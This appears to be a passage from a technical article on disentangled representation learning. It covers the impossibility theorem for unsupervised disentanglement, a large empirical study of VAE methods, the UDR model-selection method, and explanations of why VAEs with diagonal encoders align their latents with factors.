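∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · [pⱼ(uⱼ)/φ(nⱼ)] · [φ(wᵢ)/pᵢ(fᵢ(u))]

The densities are positive, so the derivative can't be zero unless Aᵢⱼ is, and A has no zero entries.

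The proof still needs infinitely many such matrices. For any α between 0 and 0.5, let v be the unit vector with v₁ = √α and all other entries equal to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). The matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, a *Householder transformation*, reflects space in the plane perpendicular to v. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ², and its other entries are −2vᵢvⱼ (the paper's appendix omits the 2, which doesn't affect the argument). None of these is zero, and each α gives a different matrix. With two factors, α ≈ 0.146 gives a 45-degree rotation apart from a flipped sign.

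Directly rotating a square of uniformly distributed positions would be detectable, as in linear ICA. The four steps avoid this by mapping the square to a round Gaussian cloud, rotating the cloud, and mapping it back to the same square.

### Two uniform factors

Suppose a sprite's horizontal position u₁ and vertical position u₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The ranks then equal the positions, so only the Gaussian step, the rotation and the way back remain. With a 45-degree rotation,

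w₁ = (n₁ − n₂)/√2 and w₂ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2

| Position (u₁, u₂) | Gaussian (n₁, n₂) | Rotated (w₁, w₂) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | (−1.28, 0) | (−0.91, −0.91) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

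Moving the sprite horizontally from 0.1 to 0.9, at a fixed height of 0.5, raises both new coordinates from about 0.18 to 0.82. Moving it vertically from the centre to 0.9 lowers one new coordinate to 0.18 and raises the other to 0.82. A latent traversal would also show the mixing. If the sprite starts at the centre, raising only the first new coordinate from 0.50 to 0.82 moves the sprite diagonally to (0.74, 0.26).

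Across all images, however, the new coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like the positions. The earlier argument about InfoGAN also depends on a map of this kind, because it mixes two uniform latents and keeps their joint distribution uniform.

### Why images cannot separate the two models

Imagine two programs that generate images. The *plain* program draws z from p(z) and passes it to a decoder. The *mixing* program draws ẑ from the same distribution, computes f⁻¹(ẑ), and passes the result to the same decoder. Because f preserves the distribution, f⁻¹(ẑ) has the distribution of z. The decoder therefore receives the same inputs with the same frequencies in both programs, and the images have the same distribution:

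p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz = ∫ p(x|f⁻¹(ẑ)) p(ẑ) dẑ

In the sprite example, the factors of the plain program are the horizontal and vertical positions, and the factors of the mixing program are the new coordinates ẑ. Suppose a method receives images from one of the programs and returns a code with one latent per position. This code is disentangled if the images came from the plain program, but entangled if they came from the mixing program, because changing one coordinate of ẑ changes both positions. If the method returned ẑ, the code would be disentangled for the mixing program and entangled for the plain one.

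More data don't help, because the two programs produce the same distribution of images and even an infinite sample couldn't distinguish them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest neighbours converges to the right answer as the number of labelled examples grows. A penalty on total correlation doesn't help either, since the true total correlation is zero for both z and ẑ.

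Using random seeds does not get around this result either. Ten programs that differ only in the angle of the rotation, from 0 to 81 degrees in steps of 9, all produce the same distribution of images, so a method has the same chance of returning any given code for each program. A code that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other nine, because their angles never differ by a multiple of 90 degrees. The method's chances of returning a disentangled code for each of the ten programs therefore add up to at most 100 per cent, so for at least one program the chance is 10 per cent or less. With more angles, the lowest chance gets arbitrarily close to zero.

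Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. In his dissertation, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello lists several technical differences from the 1999 result. The theorem allows a noisy decoder, images with any number of dimensions and any factorised density for the factors, and its function f acts on latents rather than observations. He also emphasises that the theorem shows the alternative models to be completely entangled with each other. This matters because having infinitely many solutions can be harmless, as when they differ only in the scale of a latent.

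### Scope

Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem only for factorised priors, though they expect a similar result for other priors. The Gaussian example of height and foot length supports that expectation. Define

h′ = 1.65h − 1.18l and l′ = 1.18h − 0.24l

Up to rounding, h′ and l′ have the same variances and correlation as h and l, and so the same joint Gaussian distribution, even though each mixes both factors. Correlation between the factors alone therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity.

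The theorem also requires factors with a density, which excludes factors that take only a few values, such as shape. In dSprites every factor is discrete and every combination occurs equally often, so any reassignment of the 737,280 combinations to the images preserves the distribution. Most reassignments would give unrelated codes to nearly identical images. But unequal probabilities can make discrete factors easier to recover. If two independent features are present in 30 and 40 per cent of the images, the four combinations have different probabilities (0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42), so no reassignment preserves the distribution.

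"Completely entangled" only requires the derivatives to be non-zero, so it is a weaker condition than it sounds. With two factors and α = 0.001, the diagonal entries of A have size 0.998 and the others 0.063, so each new coordinate follows one factor almost perfectly. A disentanglement score would barely change. The theorem still matters in practice because the same construction allows any angle, including 45 degrees, where the factors mix equally.

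The argument also assumes that the decoder can first undo f, as the mixing program requires, and that the researcher sees only separate images. Some restrictions on the decoder rule out the mixing program, and extra observations, such as pairs of images known to share a factor, can reveal which program produced the images.

Locatello and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice. The architecture or training procedure may favour a disentangled solution over the entangled ones, so a trained network may settle on it. They ask researchers to state such inductive biases explicitly, and they distinguish a model's bias, which selects some solutions over others, from the match between that bias and the data, which makes the selected solutions the right ones.

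A bias in the model isn't enough to identify the factors. For example, some 3D printers drive the print head with two motors through crossed belts, so turning one motor alone moves the head diagonally. Others have a separate motor for each direction. A network biased toward horizontal and vertical axes would find the same axes in photographs of either design. If the factors are the positions of the motors, those axes are wrong for the crossed-belt printer.

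The theorem was the starting point for the experiments in the same paper. Locatello writes in his dissertation that the original plan was to find out which inductive bias made existing methods work, and then use that knowledge to build a better method.

### Whether the entangled decoder is more complex

A natural objection is that the mixing program does everything the plain program does, but must first compute f⁻¹ before it can draw anything. If training favours simple functions, or if we prefer simple explanations, the plain program should have the advantage.

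For a VAE with a standard normal prior, the objection that the mixed decoder would be more complex is weak. The latents are already Gaussian, so f is just a rotation, given by a matrix A. The true decoder's first layer multiplies the latents by a weight matrix W. The mixed decoder undoes the rotation by using WAᵀ instead, a matrix of the same size, and its remaining layers are unchanged. It therefore has the same number of parameters and the same sum of squared weights, a common penalty on complexity.

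The objection is stronger when the latents are uniform, because f then has to distort the square. The derivatives of f have size 0.71 at the centre. At (0.99, 0.5), those with respect to the first coordinate have size 2.7, and they grow without limit towards the edge. The derivatives of f⁻¹ also grow without limit towards the edge. A penalty on decoders whose output changes too abruptly could therefore favour the plain decoder. But the researcher chose the uniform prior, and the same factors on a Gaussian scale fit the images equally well. On that scale, the rotation causes no distortion.

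One could instead measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that implements the decoder. The mixed decoder is then longer by at most the length of a program for f⁻¹, plus a small constant. For a 45-degree rotation, the program for f⁻¹ is a few lines of code. The mixed decoder is shorter than the original if the simplest way to draw the images uses the mixed coordinates.

Bayesian methods for nonlinear ICA handle the ambiguity by assigning a prior probability to every possible decoder. This gives a definite answer, but the odds between the plain and mixed decoders depend only on the prior, because both decoders assign the same probability to any set of images. If the prior favours the plain decoder by 20 to 1, the odds are still 20 to 1 after a million images.

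To turn the objection into an argument for disentanglement, one would have to define complexity and show that mixing the true factors always increases it. One would also need evidence that the factors of interest give the simplest decoder for the data, which is doubtful for the printer with crossed belts. Finally, the training procedure would have to find decoders that are simple by the chosen definition. These requirements are close to Locatello and colleagues' call for explicit biases on both the model and the data.

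*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) offers one such measure. It is zero when changes to different latents move the observation in perpendicular directions, and it grows as those directions get closer together. Under suitable assumptions about the true decoder, the measure is above zero for Darmois's false solutions and for those that rotate the latents on a Gaussian scale. The 2023 follow-up extends the approach to observations with more dimensions than latents. For decoders that preserve angles, the result on rotations holds only if the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian latent with the others. If all the latents are standard normal, the rotation also preserves angles, so the measure is zero for both the true decoder and the rotated one. Identifiability would require the measure to exclude every other false solution as well as these known ones.

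## The 2019 study of 12,000 trained models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods have biases that happen to suit the usual data sets. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same paper by training six VAE-based methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE) many times. The random seed affected the disentanglement scores about as much as the choice of method, and they found no way to recognise a good run without labels.

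### Design

They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds each, on seven data sets: dSprites and its three variants, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. The strengths were:

| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final target C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
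| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I and II | λ_od | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

All methods otherwise used the same convolutional network, optimiser and batch size of 64 images, with ten latents and 300,000 training steps. Locatello and colleagues fixed these settings and the regularisation strengths in advance, taking the strengths partly from earlier papers. They didn't add strengths after seeing the results, since that would have biased the comparison, but they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values.

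Locatello and colleagues also wrote their own implementations of every method and score, because few official ones were available. Some details therefore differ from the original papers. For example, β-TCVAE originally used batches of 2,048 and DIP-VAE batches of 400. Repeating the study would take about 2.5 years on a single Nvidia P100 processor, or roughly an hour and three quarters per model. They released more than 10,000 of the trained models, which later researchers reused.

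The data are mostly synthetic images with a few independent, uniformly distributed factors and no confounders. This limits how far the results generalise, but it should make the task easier, so failures on these data are informative. The single architecture is a more serious limitation, because the study held constant many choices that could supply a useful inductive bias, such as the type of network, the number of latents and the reconstruction loss.

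In 2020, Locatello and colleagues published a journal version with over 14,000 models. It added an eighth data set, MPI3D, which consists of real images of a robotic arm, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Method, strength and seed

For each data set and disentanglement score, Locatello and colleagues calculated how much of the variance they could predict from the method alone. The average was 37 per cent, which rose to 59 per cent when they also used the penalty strength. The other 41 per cent is variation between models that differ only in their random seed.

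Even if the method explains 37 per cent of the variance in scores, the standard deviation within a method is still √0.63, or 79 per cent, of the overall standard deviation.

The shares vary a lot between data sets. Averaged over the six scores in the study, they are:

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
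| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |

Without the Scream-dSprites and SmallNORB data sets, the method would explain only 26 per cent of the variance on average, and the method and regularization strength together would explain 50 per cent. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on Scream-dSprites, which may be part of the reason the method explains so much of the variance on that data set.

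Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets, but none was consistently better than the others. On Cars3D, the scores at different regularization strengths overlap so much that a run with a poorly chosen strength often beats one with a well-chosen strength if its random seed is better. A method's best run is therefore a poor guide to how its next run will score. This is a problem for papers that report selected runs, as InfoGAN did in its figures.

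The percentages depend on which settings the study varied. A wider range of strengths would probably have given strength a larger share, and varying the architecture would have added another source of variance. Neither change would have affected the spread between seeds at a given setting.

### Total correlation of samples and of means

The penalties for dependent latents usually apply to codes sampled from the encoder, but researchers use the encoder's means as the code. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the means are also independent when the samples are.

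They encoded 10,000 images with each model, once by sampling and once by taking the means. They then computed the total correlation of a Gaussian with the same covariance as the codes:

TC = −½ ln det P

where P is the matrix of correlations between latents. For two latents with correlation ρ, this is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), as in the earlier example. A high value shows that the latents are dependent. A low value only shows that they are nearly uncorrelated, because the estimate ignores other kinds of dependence.

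For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples on every data set but substantially raised that of the means. The rise was milder for FactorVAE, and AnnealedVAE's means had a very high total correlation overall. DIP-VAE-II had nearly uncorrelated means on some data sets, such as Shapes3D, but not on dSprites. Only DIP-VAE-I kept the total correlation of the means consistently low, as expected, since it penalises their covariance directly.

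The encoder's noise can make the total correlation of the sampled latents much lower than that of their means. Suppose the means of two latents each have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled latents then have variance 1 and covariance 0.09, so their correlation is only 0.09. The total correlation is 0.004 nats for the samples and 0.83 nats for the means.

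*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) also concludes that a low total correlation of the samples doesn't guarantee a low total correlation of the means, and attributes the difference to how the means are distributed.

The calculation also suggests a reason for the effect of stronger penalties. These penalties push many latents towards the prior, so each one's mean hardly varies and most of its variance is noise. Total correlation ignores scale, so a latent whose mean varies by a thousandth counts as much as one that encodes position. Some of the high total correlation may therefore come from latents that the model barely uses, so a high value doesn't prove that the useful ones are entangled.

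DIP-VAE-I provides a rough test of whether correlated means are what prevents disentanglement. Its means are nearly uncorrelated, yet in the journal paper by Locatello and colleagues its scores are comparable to those of the other methods, except for a lower interventional robustness score. Removing the correlations is evidently not enough for disentanglement, as the rotation problem would suggest.

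### Choosing a model without labels

Suppose someone trains all 1,800 combinations of method, strength and seed on a new data set without labels, and wants to keep the most disentangled model. They could use a disentanglement score to find it, but computing the score would require labels. Locatello and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't use such scores to tune their methods. A high score for some setting and seed shows that a good model exists, but doesn't help anyone find it without labels.

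"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" plots each method's median score over 50 seeds against the penalty strength, to look for a rule of thumb for choosing a method and its penalty strength. No method was consistently best, and no method had a strength that worked well on all data sets and scores.

The study then tested whether disentanglement could be predicted from quantities that can be computed without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation. A quantity that tracked disentanglement could be used to select individual runs as well as good hyperparameter settings. Some were correlated with some of the disentanglement scores, but there was no clear pattern, which is less surprising given the impossibility theorem.

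The last option was to find good settings on a data set with labels and transfer them to one without. The test worked as follows:

1. Draw a seed, a disentanglement score and a data set at random. Among the models trained with that seed on that data set, find the method and strength with the highest score.
2. Take a model with the same method and strength but a newly drawn seed, on the same data set or a different one.
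3. Compare it with a randomly chosen model, using the same score or a different one. Count a win if the transferred setting does at least as well.

Over 10,000 trials, the transferred setting won this often (the journal version's figures are in brackets):

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% (81.9%) | 59.3% (59.6%) |
| Different score | 62.6% (62.1%) | 54.9% (52.7%) |

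Random choice would win about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as wins. Reaching 80.7 per cent requires labels on the target data set, so that result doesn't help someone who has none. With a new data set, the advantage over random choice is small, and it nearly disappears if the score changes too.

This test probably understates how well settings can transfer between data sets, because it picks the setting from a single seed. Someone with a labelled data set could train each setting with many seeds and choose the one with the best median score. But when Locatello and colleagues compared medians, good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which are nearly the same data. Even with the best setting, the seed would still be chosen at random.

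### Agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed selecting models by how similar their codes are to those of other models. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another more than entangled codes do.

Computing it requires training many models with the same settings but different seeds, then comparing each model with several others. For each pair, both encoders process the same images. Each entry R(a, b) of a matrix R measures how closely latent a of the first model is related to latent b of the second, using either a rank correlation or the weight in a lasso regression. The entries are absolute values because two models may encode the same factor in opposite directions.

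If two codes match one to one, each row and column of R has a single large entry. For each latent that carries information, the program therefore takes the largest entry r in its row or column and computes

r² / (sum of the row or column)

The score of a pair is the average over the informative latents of both models, meaning those whose KL divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01. A model's UDR is the median score of its pairs.

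For example, if one model encodes position as (x, y) and another as (y, −x), each row of R contains a 1 and a 0, so the score is 1. If the second model's latents are rotated by 45 degrees, all the entries are about 0.71, and the score is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35. Duan and colleagues rejected some standard measures of network similarity because they ignore rotations, which would make them useless here.

But two models rotated by the *same* 45 degrees also get a score of 1, so UDR works only if entangled runs disagree. Duan and colleagues base this assumption partly on experiments in which networks trained with different seeds learned different internal codes. For the claim that disentangled runs agree, they rely on a theoretical analysis of VAEs by Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, whose own experiments covered only β-VAE. Duan and colleagues report that it also holds for the other methods except DIP-VAE-I.

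Agreement between models doesn't get around the impossibility theorem, because it can show that the models share a bias but not that the bias suits the data. With the crossed-belt printer, for example, all the models might agree on the wrong axes, and UDR would still be high. Duan and colleagues accept this because they don't require one correct list of factors. Colour can be split into hue and saturation or into red, green and blue, and UDR is high for whichever split the models consistently find.

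They tested UDR on 5,400 models, reusing checkpoints from the 2019 study for dSprites and Shapes3D. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings of four label-based scores, rising to 0.60 when they compared models across settings as well as within them. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. If the scores were roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that UDR orders about 69 per cent of model pairs the same way as a label-based score, compared with 74 per cent for two label-based scores. That is a good result for a method without labels, though it still gets many pairs wrong.

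UDR also needs relatively few models. For β-VAE on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.60 with twenty, and barely improved with more.

UDR is better at choosing settings than at choosing runs. If only one run in 50 is disentangled, its representation differs from the other 49, so it gets a low score. Duan and colleagues call this the *herd effect*, and note that comparisons within one setting pull each model's score towards the group's average. They recommend comparing models across all settings when selecting an individual run, but this would still miss a lone good model. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), which builds on UDR, also treats high agreement as evidence that a set of models is disentangled.

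UDR also favours models that find fewer factors. A model that encodes only horizontal and vertical position can get a perfect score, and Duan and colleagues found that models missing some factors often scored higher than those with all of them. They suggest comparing models with the same number of informative latents. UDR also assumes that factors are continuous and that each latent rises or falls steadily with its factor, so it doesn't suit shapes or full rotations.

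Locatello and colleagues wrote in the journal version that UDR may help select stable settings, but that unsupervised model selection remains unsolved. In their commentary for practitioners, they recommend exploring such methods further, or using a few labels or weak supervision.

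## Why variational autoencoders sometimes align their latents with the factors

The impossibility theorem shows that one can rotate the latents of a VAE with a standard normal prior by any angle without changing the distribution of images it generates. If training favoured none of these rotations, a latent would track a single factor only rarely and by chance. Yet *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) reports an average MIG of 0.60 for β-VAE on Shapes3D over ten random seeds. An ordinary autoencoder, which has neither encoder noise nor a KL term, averaged 0.06, so something in the VAE must favour particular axes.

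### Encoder noise and perpendicular effects

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference to the encoder's diagonal covariance, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected. They proved that rotating the latents leaves the evidence lower bound unchanged as long as the encoder's noise can rotate too. A diagonal covariance prevents this because it keeps the axes of the noise ellipse around each code parallel to the latent axes. The title calls the effect an accident because researchers had chosen diagonal covariances for ease of computation.

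The effect on the decoder follows in four steps.

1. Near any given code the decoder is roughly linear. Let c_j be column j of its Jacobian, the direction and amount by which the image changes per unit of latent j. Noise with variance σ_j² on each latent then adds Σ σ_j²‖c_j‖² to the average squared reconstruction error.
2. The KL term makes it expensive to reduce the noise, because it contains −½ log σ_j² for each latent. If training holds this part of the KL term constant, the product of the variances is constant too, and lowering the noise on one latent means raising it on another.
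3. The cheapest arrangement puts more noise on latents with less effect on the image, until every latent contributes equally to the error. The remaining error depends on the product of the column lengths.
4. Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume of the box that they span. The product of the lengths is never smaller than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. The error from noise is therefore lowest when different latents change the image in perpendicular directions.

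Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder that maps two latents to three pixels, (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The columns of its matrix have squared lengths 50 and 3. If the two noise variances must multiply to 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Turning the latent axes by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the smallest possible error, to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so a small rotation from the original axes would lower the error to about 23.2.

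Principal component analysis also describes data by perpendicular directions, which it ranks by variance. For linear models, Zietlow and colleagues later proved that if the reconstructions stay fixed, the axes with the least noise error are exactly the principal components. The result for nonlinear decoders is weaker. The effects of the latents only tend to be perpendicular around each code, and the result covers only the part of the loss that comes from noise. It also assumes that each latent is either precise or ignored by the decoder. This assumption seems safe, since the simplified KL term that follows from it stayed within 3 per cent of the real one for at least 90 per cent of training on all five data sets that Rolínek and colleagues tried.

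### The price of a 45-degree turn

One can also express the preference in nats. The evidence lower bound falls short of the log probability of an image by the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior. With a linear decoder and Gaussian pixel noise, the true posterior is Gaussian. Let P be its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix. The best diagonal encoder gives latent a the precision P_aa, and the shortfall is

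½ [Σ ln P_aa − ln det P]

*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) uses the same expression for decoders that are only locally linear.

Suppose the true posterior has precisions 9 and 1 along the two latent axes. P is diagonal, so the shortfall is zero. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries become 5 and the off-diagonal entries have size 4. The determinant is still 9, so the shortfall is

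½ ln(25/9) = 0.51 nats

for each image. Since the prior also has precision 1, the second latent carries no information about the image here, and the turn would spread the contents of one latent over two. If both latents carry information, with precisions 9 and 4, the same turn costs 0.08 nats. With equal precisions, P is a multiple of the identity matrix, which looks the same from every angle. The turn then costs nothing, and the axes stay arbitrary.

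The distribution of the factors can determine the latent axes even when the factors affect the image equally. For example, moving a round dot by one pixel changes the image equally whether it moves horizontally or vertically. But if the positions uniformly fill a square and the latents match a Gaussian prior, the decoder has to stretch the latents unevenly. With positions from 0 to 1, a small step in the vertical latent moves a dot at (0.9, 0.5) 2.3 times as far as the same step in the horizontal latent. If the encoder's noise is small, rotating the latents by 45 degrees raises the loss by about 0.3 nats at that position and leaves it unchanged at the centre.

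### Removing the diagonal covariance

If this account is right, a VAE with a full covariance matrix should lose its advantage. Rolínek and colleagues trained one on dSprites. On a variant of MIG, the usual β-VAE averaged 0.33, the full-covariance version 0.12, and an ordinary autoencoder 0.09. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian were also much closer to perpendicular in the usual β-VAE. Even among runs that differed only in seed and training time, those with more nearly perpendicular columns scored higher, so some of the variation between seeds is associated with how close to perpendicular the columns become in training.

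*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into a more flexible distribution, replaces the diagonal Gaussian at the encoder's output and the rest of β-VAE stays the same. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. A flow can match the independent prior better than a diagonal Gaussian can, so the scores should have risen if independence were what separated the factors. Replacing the encoder's distribution could affect training in other ways, but the full-covariance experiment changes less and supports the same conclusion.

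### Changing the data

Perpendicular effects help align the latents with the true factors only if the factors also have perpendicular effects on the images. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images slightly so that the VAE's preferred axes would no longer match the factors.

They trained several β-VAEs on the same data and kept the most and the least disentangled. A further network then learned a small change to each image that made the images easier to decode from the entangled code and harder to decode from the disentangled one. The change depended only on the image's factors, so the altered data set had the same factors in the same combinations. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites, where the original pixels are 0 or 1, or by more than 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The table gives average MIG over ten seeds:

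| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The Shapes3D results are hard to explain in any other way. Every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images, and none did on the noisy ones. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered most of the scores, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the targeted change. PCL, which is not a VAE, was unaffected on both data sets. SlowVAE's score fell, although it learns from sequences of images, as PCL does, and has a proof of identifiability based on them.

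Tuning the penalty strength did not restore the alignment between the VAEs' latents and the factors. Much stronger penalties recovered some of it, but only once the models had started to drop factors from the code.

The experiment shows that the bias can keep the latents from aligning with the factors, though on these data it took a network trained for that purpose. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether ordinary photographs have local structure that matches the factors people care about.

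### Local isometry

A VAE's bias favors latent axes that align with the factors, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Proving identifiability requires a restriction on the decoder that rules out the wrong solutions.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss studied one such restriction, local isometry, in 2021. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) describe it as requiring that equal changes in different factors produce equally large changes in the observation, up to a fixed choice of units. The factors must also change the observation in perpendicular directions.

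Local isometry turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one. If two decoders both preserve small distances and generate the same images, the map from one's codes to the other's also preserves distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection, plus a shift. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, Comon's theorem for linear ICA rules out the rotations that mix them.

Gupta and colleagues give a simple case that violates the assumption, in which an object on a black background varies independently in hue and size. Changing the hue affects every pixel of the object, so the distance between the original and changed images grows with the square root of the object's area. Changing the size affects only the edge, so that distance grows with the square root of the perimeter. If the object becomes four times as wide, a step in hue has four times the effect and a step in size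 has twice the effect. No choice of units makes the two effects equal at both sizes, and Gupta and colleagues prove that stretching the hue and size scales separately doesn't help either.

### Independent mechanism analysis

Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops the requirement of equal effects and keeps the perpendicular directions. For a decoder with Jacobian J, the measure described earlier is

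Σ ln‖c_j‖ − ½ ln det(JᵀJ)

averaged over codes. This is the logarithm of the ratio in step 4 above, the product of the column lengths divided by the volume that they span. It is also the VAE's shortfall in the limit of small encoder noise, where P is proportional to JᵀJ. A VAE with a diagonal encoder thus pays a penalty for departing from independent mechanism analysis without anyone adding it to the objective. Simon and colleagues credit Reizinger and colleagues (2022) with a formal proof of the link.

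The original guarantee was partial, because the measure rules out only some of the false solutions. Some factors also don't have perpendicular effects. For example, suppose the factors of a white horizontal bar are its width and the position of its left edge. Moving the bar to the right darkens pixels at the left end and brightens pixels at the right end. Widening it from a fixed left edge also brightens pixels at the right end, so the two effects aren't perpendicular. A method that requires perpendicular effects can't return these factors, but it could return the bar's centre and width, or the positions of its two ends, since both pairs have perpendicular effects.

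Requiring factors to have perpendicular effects also allows more than one description of the same images. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described as (x, y) or as distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square field, x and y are independent, but distance and angle are not. On a circular field the reverse is true, so a method that looks for independent factors would return distance and angle.

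Simon and colleagues claim full identifiability for decoders with perpendicular effects if the factors are independent with at most one Gaussian among them, or if they are dependent but every combination of their values can occur. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated but meet the second condition, because a heated room on a mountain is possible. The ball's x and y on the round field don't meet it, because a ball at the far right can't also be at the top.

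The proofs also require technical conditions, one of which is that the decoder, written in terms of each factor's rank, extends smoothly to the ends of the range. Without something like this, a decoder could convert two independent uniform factors to a Gaussian scale. The factors' effects would be perpendicular, but the rotation problem of Gaussian latents would return. Another condition excludes some decoders whose directions of change vary only when several factors change together, and it would be hard to check on real images.

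Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns arbitrary decoders. In their experiments, normalizing flows without the restriction fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, while flows with a penalty on the measure above often recovered them almost perfectly. The 720 models were trained on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, built to satisfy the main assumptions, so the experiments support the theory but don't show how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

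### Latent quantisation

Hsu and colleagues (2023) restrict the code instead of the decoder's geometry. They allow each latent only a few learned values, which they call latent quantisation, and strongly penalise large weights to discourage complicated decoders. They assume that the simplest description of the data uses a limited set of values per factor and reuses them in every combination. For example, a decoder that uses the same latent value for red with every shape has less to learn than one that needs a different value for each shape.

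Quantisation alone does not guarantee identifiability, because discrete values, such as those in dSprites, can be reassigned without changing the distribution. For an object on a grid of four columns and four rows, the code (x, y) fits exactly, but so does (x, (x + y) mod 4). Under the second code, a horizontal step changes both latents. Only a preference for simpler networks can favour the first code, and that preference may not suit the data.

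Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, extend the idea from numbers to vectors. Their model gives each latent a fixed random vector and picks the latent's value from a learned list of vectors. It combines the two by circular convolution, which is approximately reversible, and adds up the results across latents. They report the best aggregate results on five of six scores across four data sets, with gains of roughly 5 to 10 per cent over the next-best method on the main ones. They also prove an upper limit on how much information the code can hold and show that the retrieved values are nearly independent. Neither result implies that a value corresponds to a true factor, for the same reason that independent latents need not correspond to true factors. The model also has 1.5 times as many latents as there are factors, and setting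 that ratio requires knowing the number of factors.

### Classes, circles and curved spaces

The principal-component account concerns smooth changes, but many data sets also contain separate classes. Kalinin analysed a simplified VAE with one typical image per class. Between two classes, the decoder blends their images in a narrow zone that forms a wall through the latent space. A diagonal encoder favours walls at right angles to a latent axis. In two dimensions, the penalty for a wall at 45 degrees is 0.001 nats when the classes barely separate and approaches ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, when they separate sharply.

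This aligns the classes with an axis, but that axis may already encode a continuous factor. Kalinin found that sharing a latent in this way can give a lower loss than storing the class on a new one. The latents' effects are still perpendicular, even though one latent mixes two factors.

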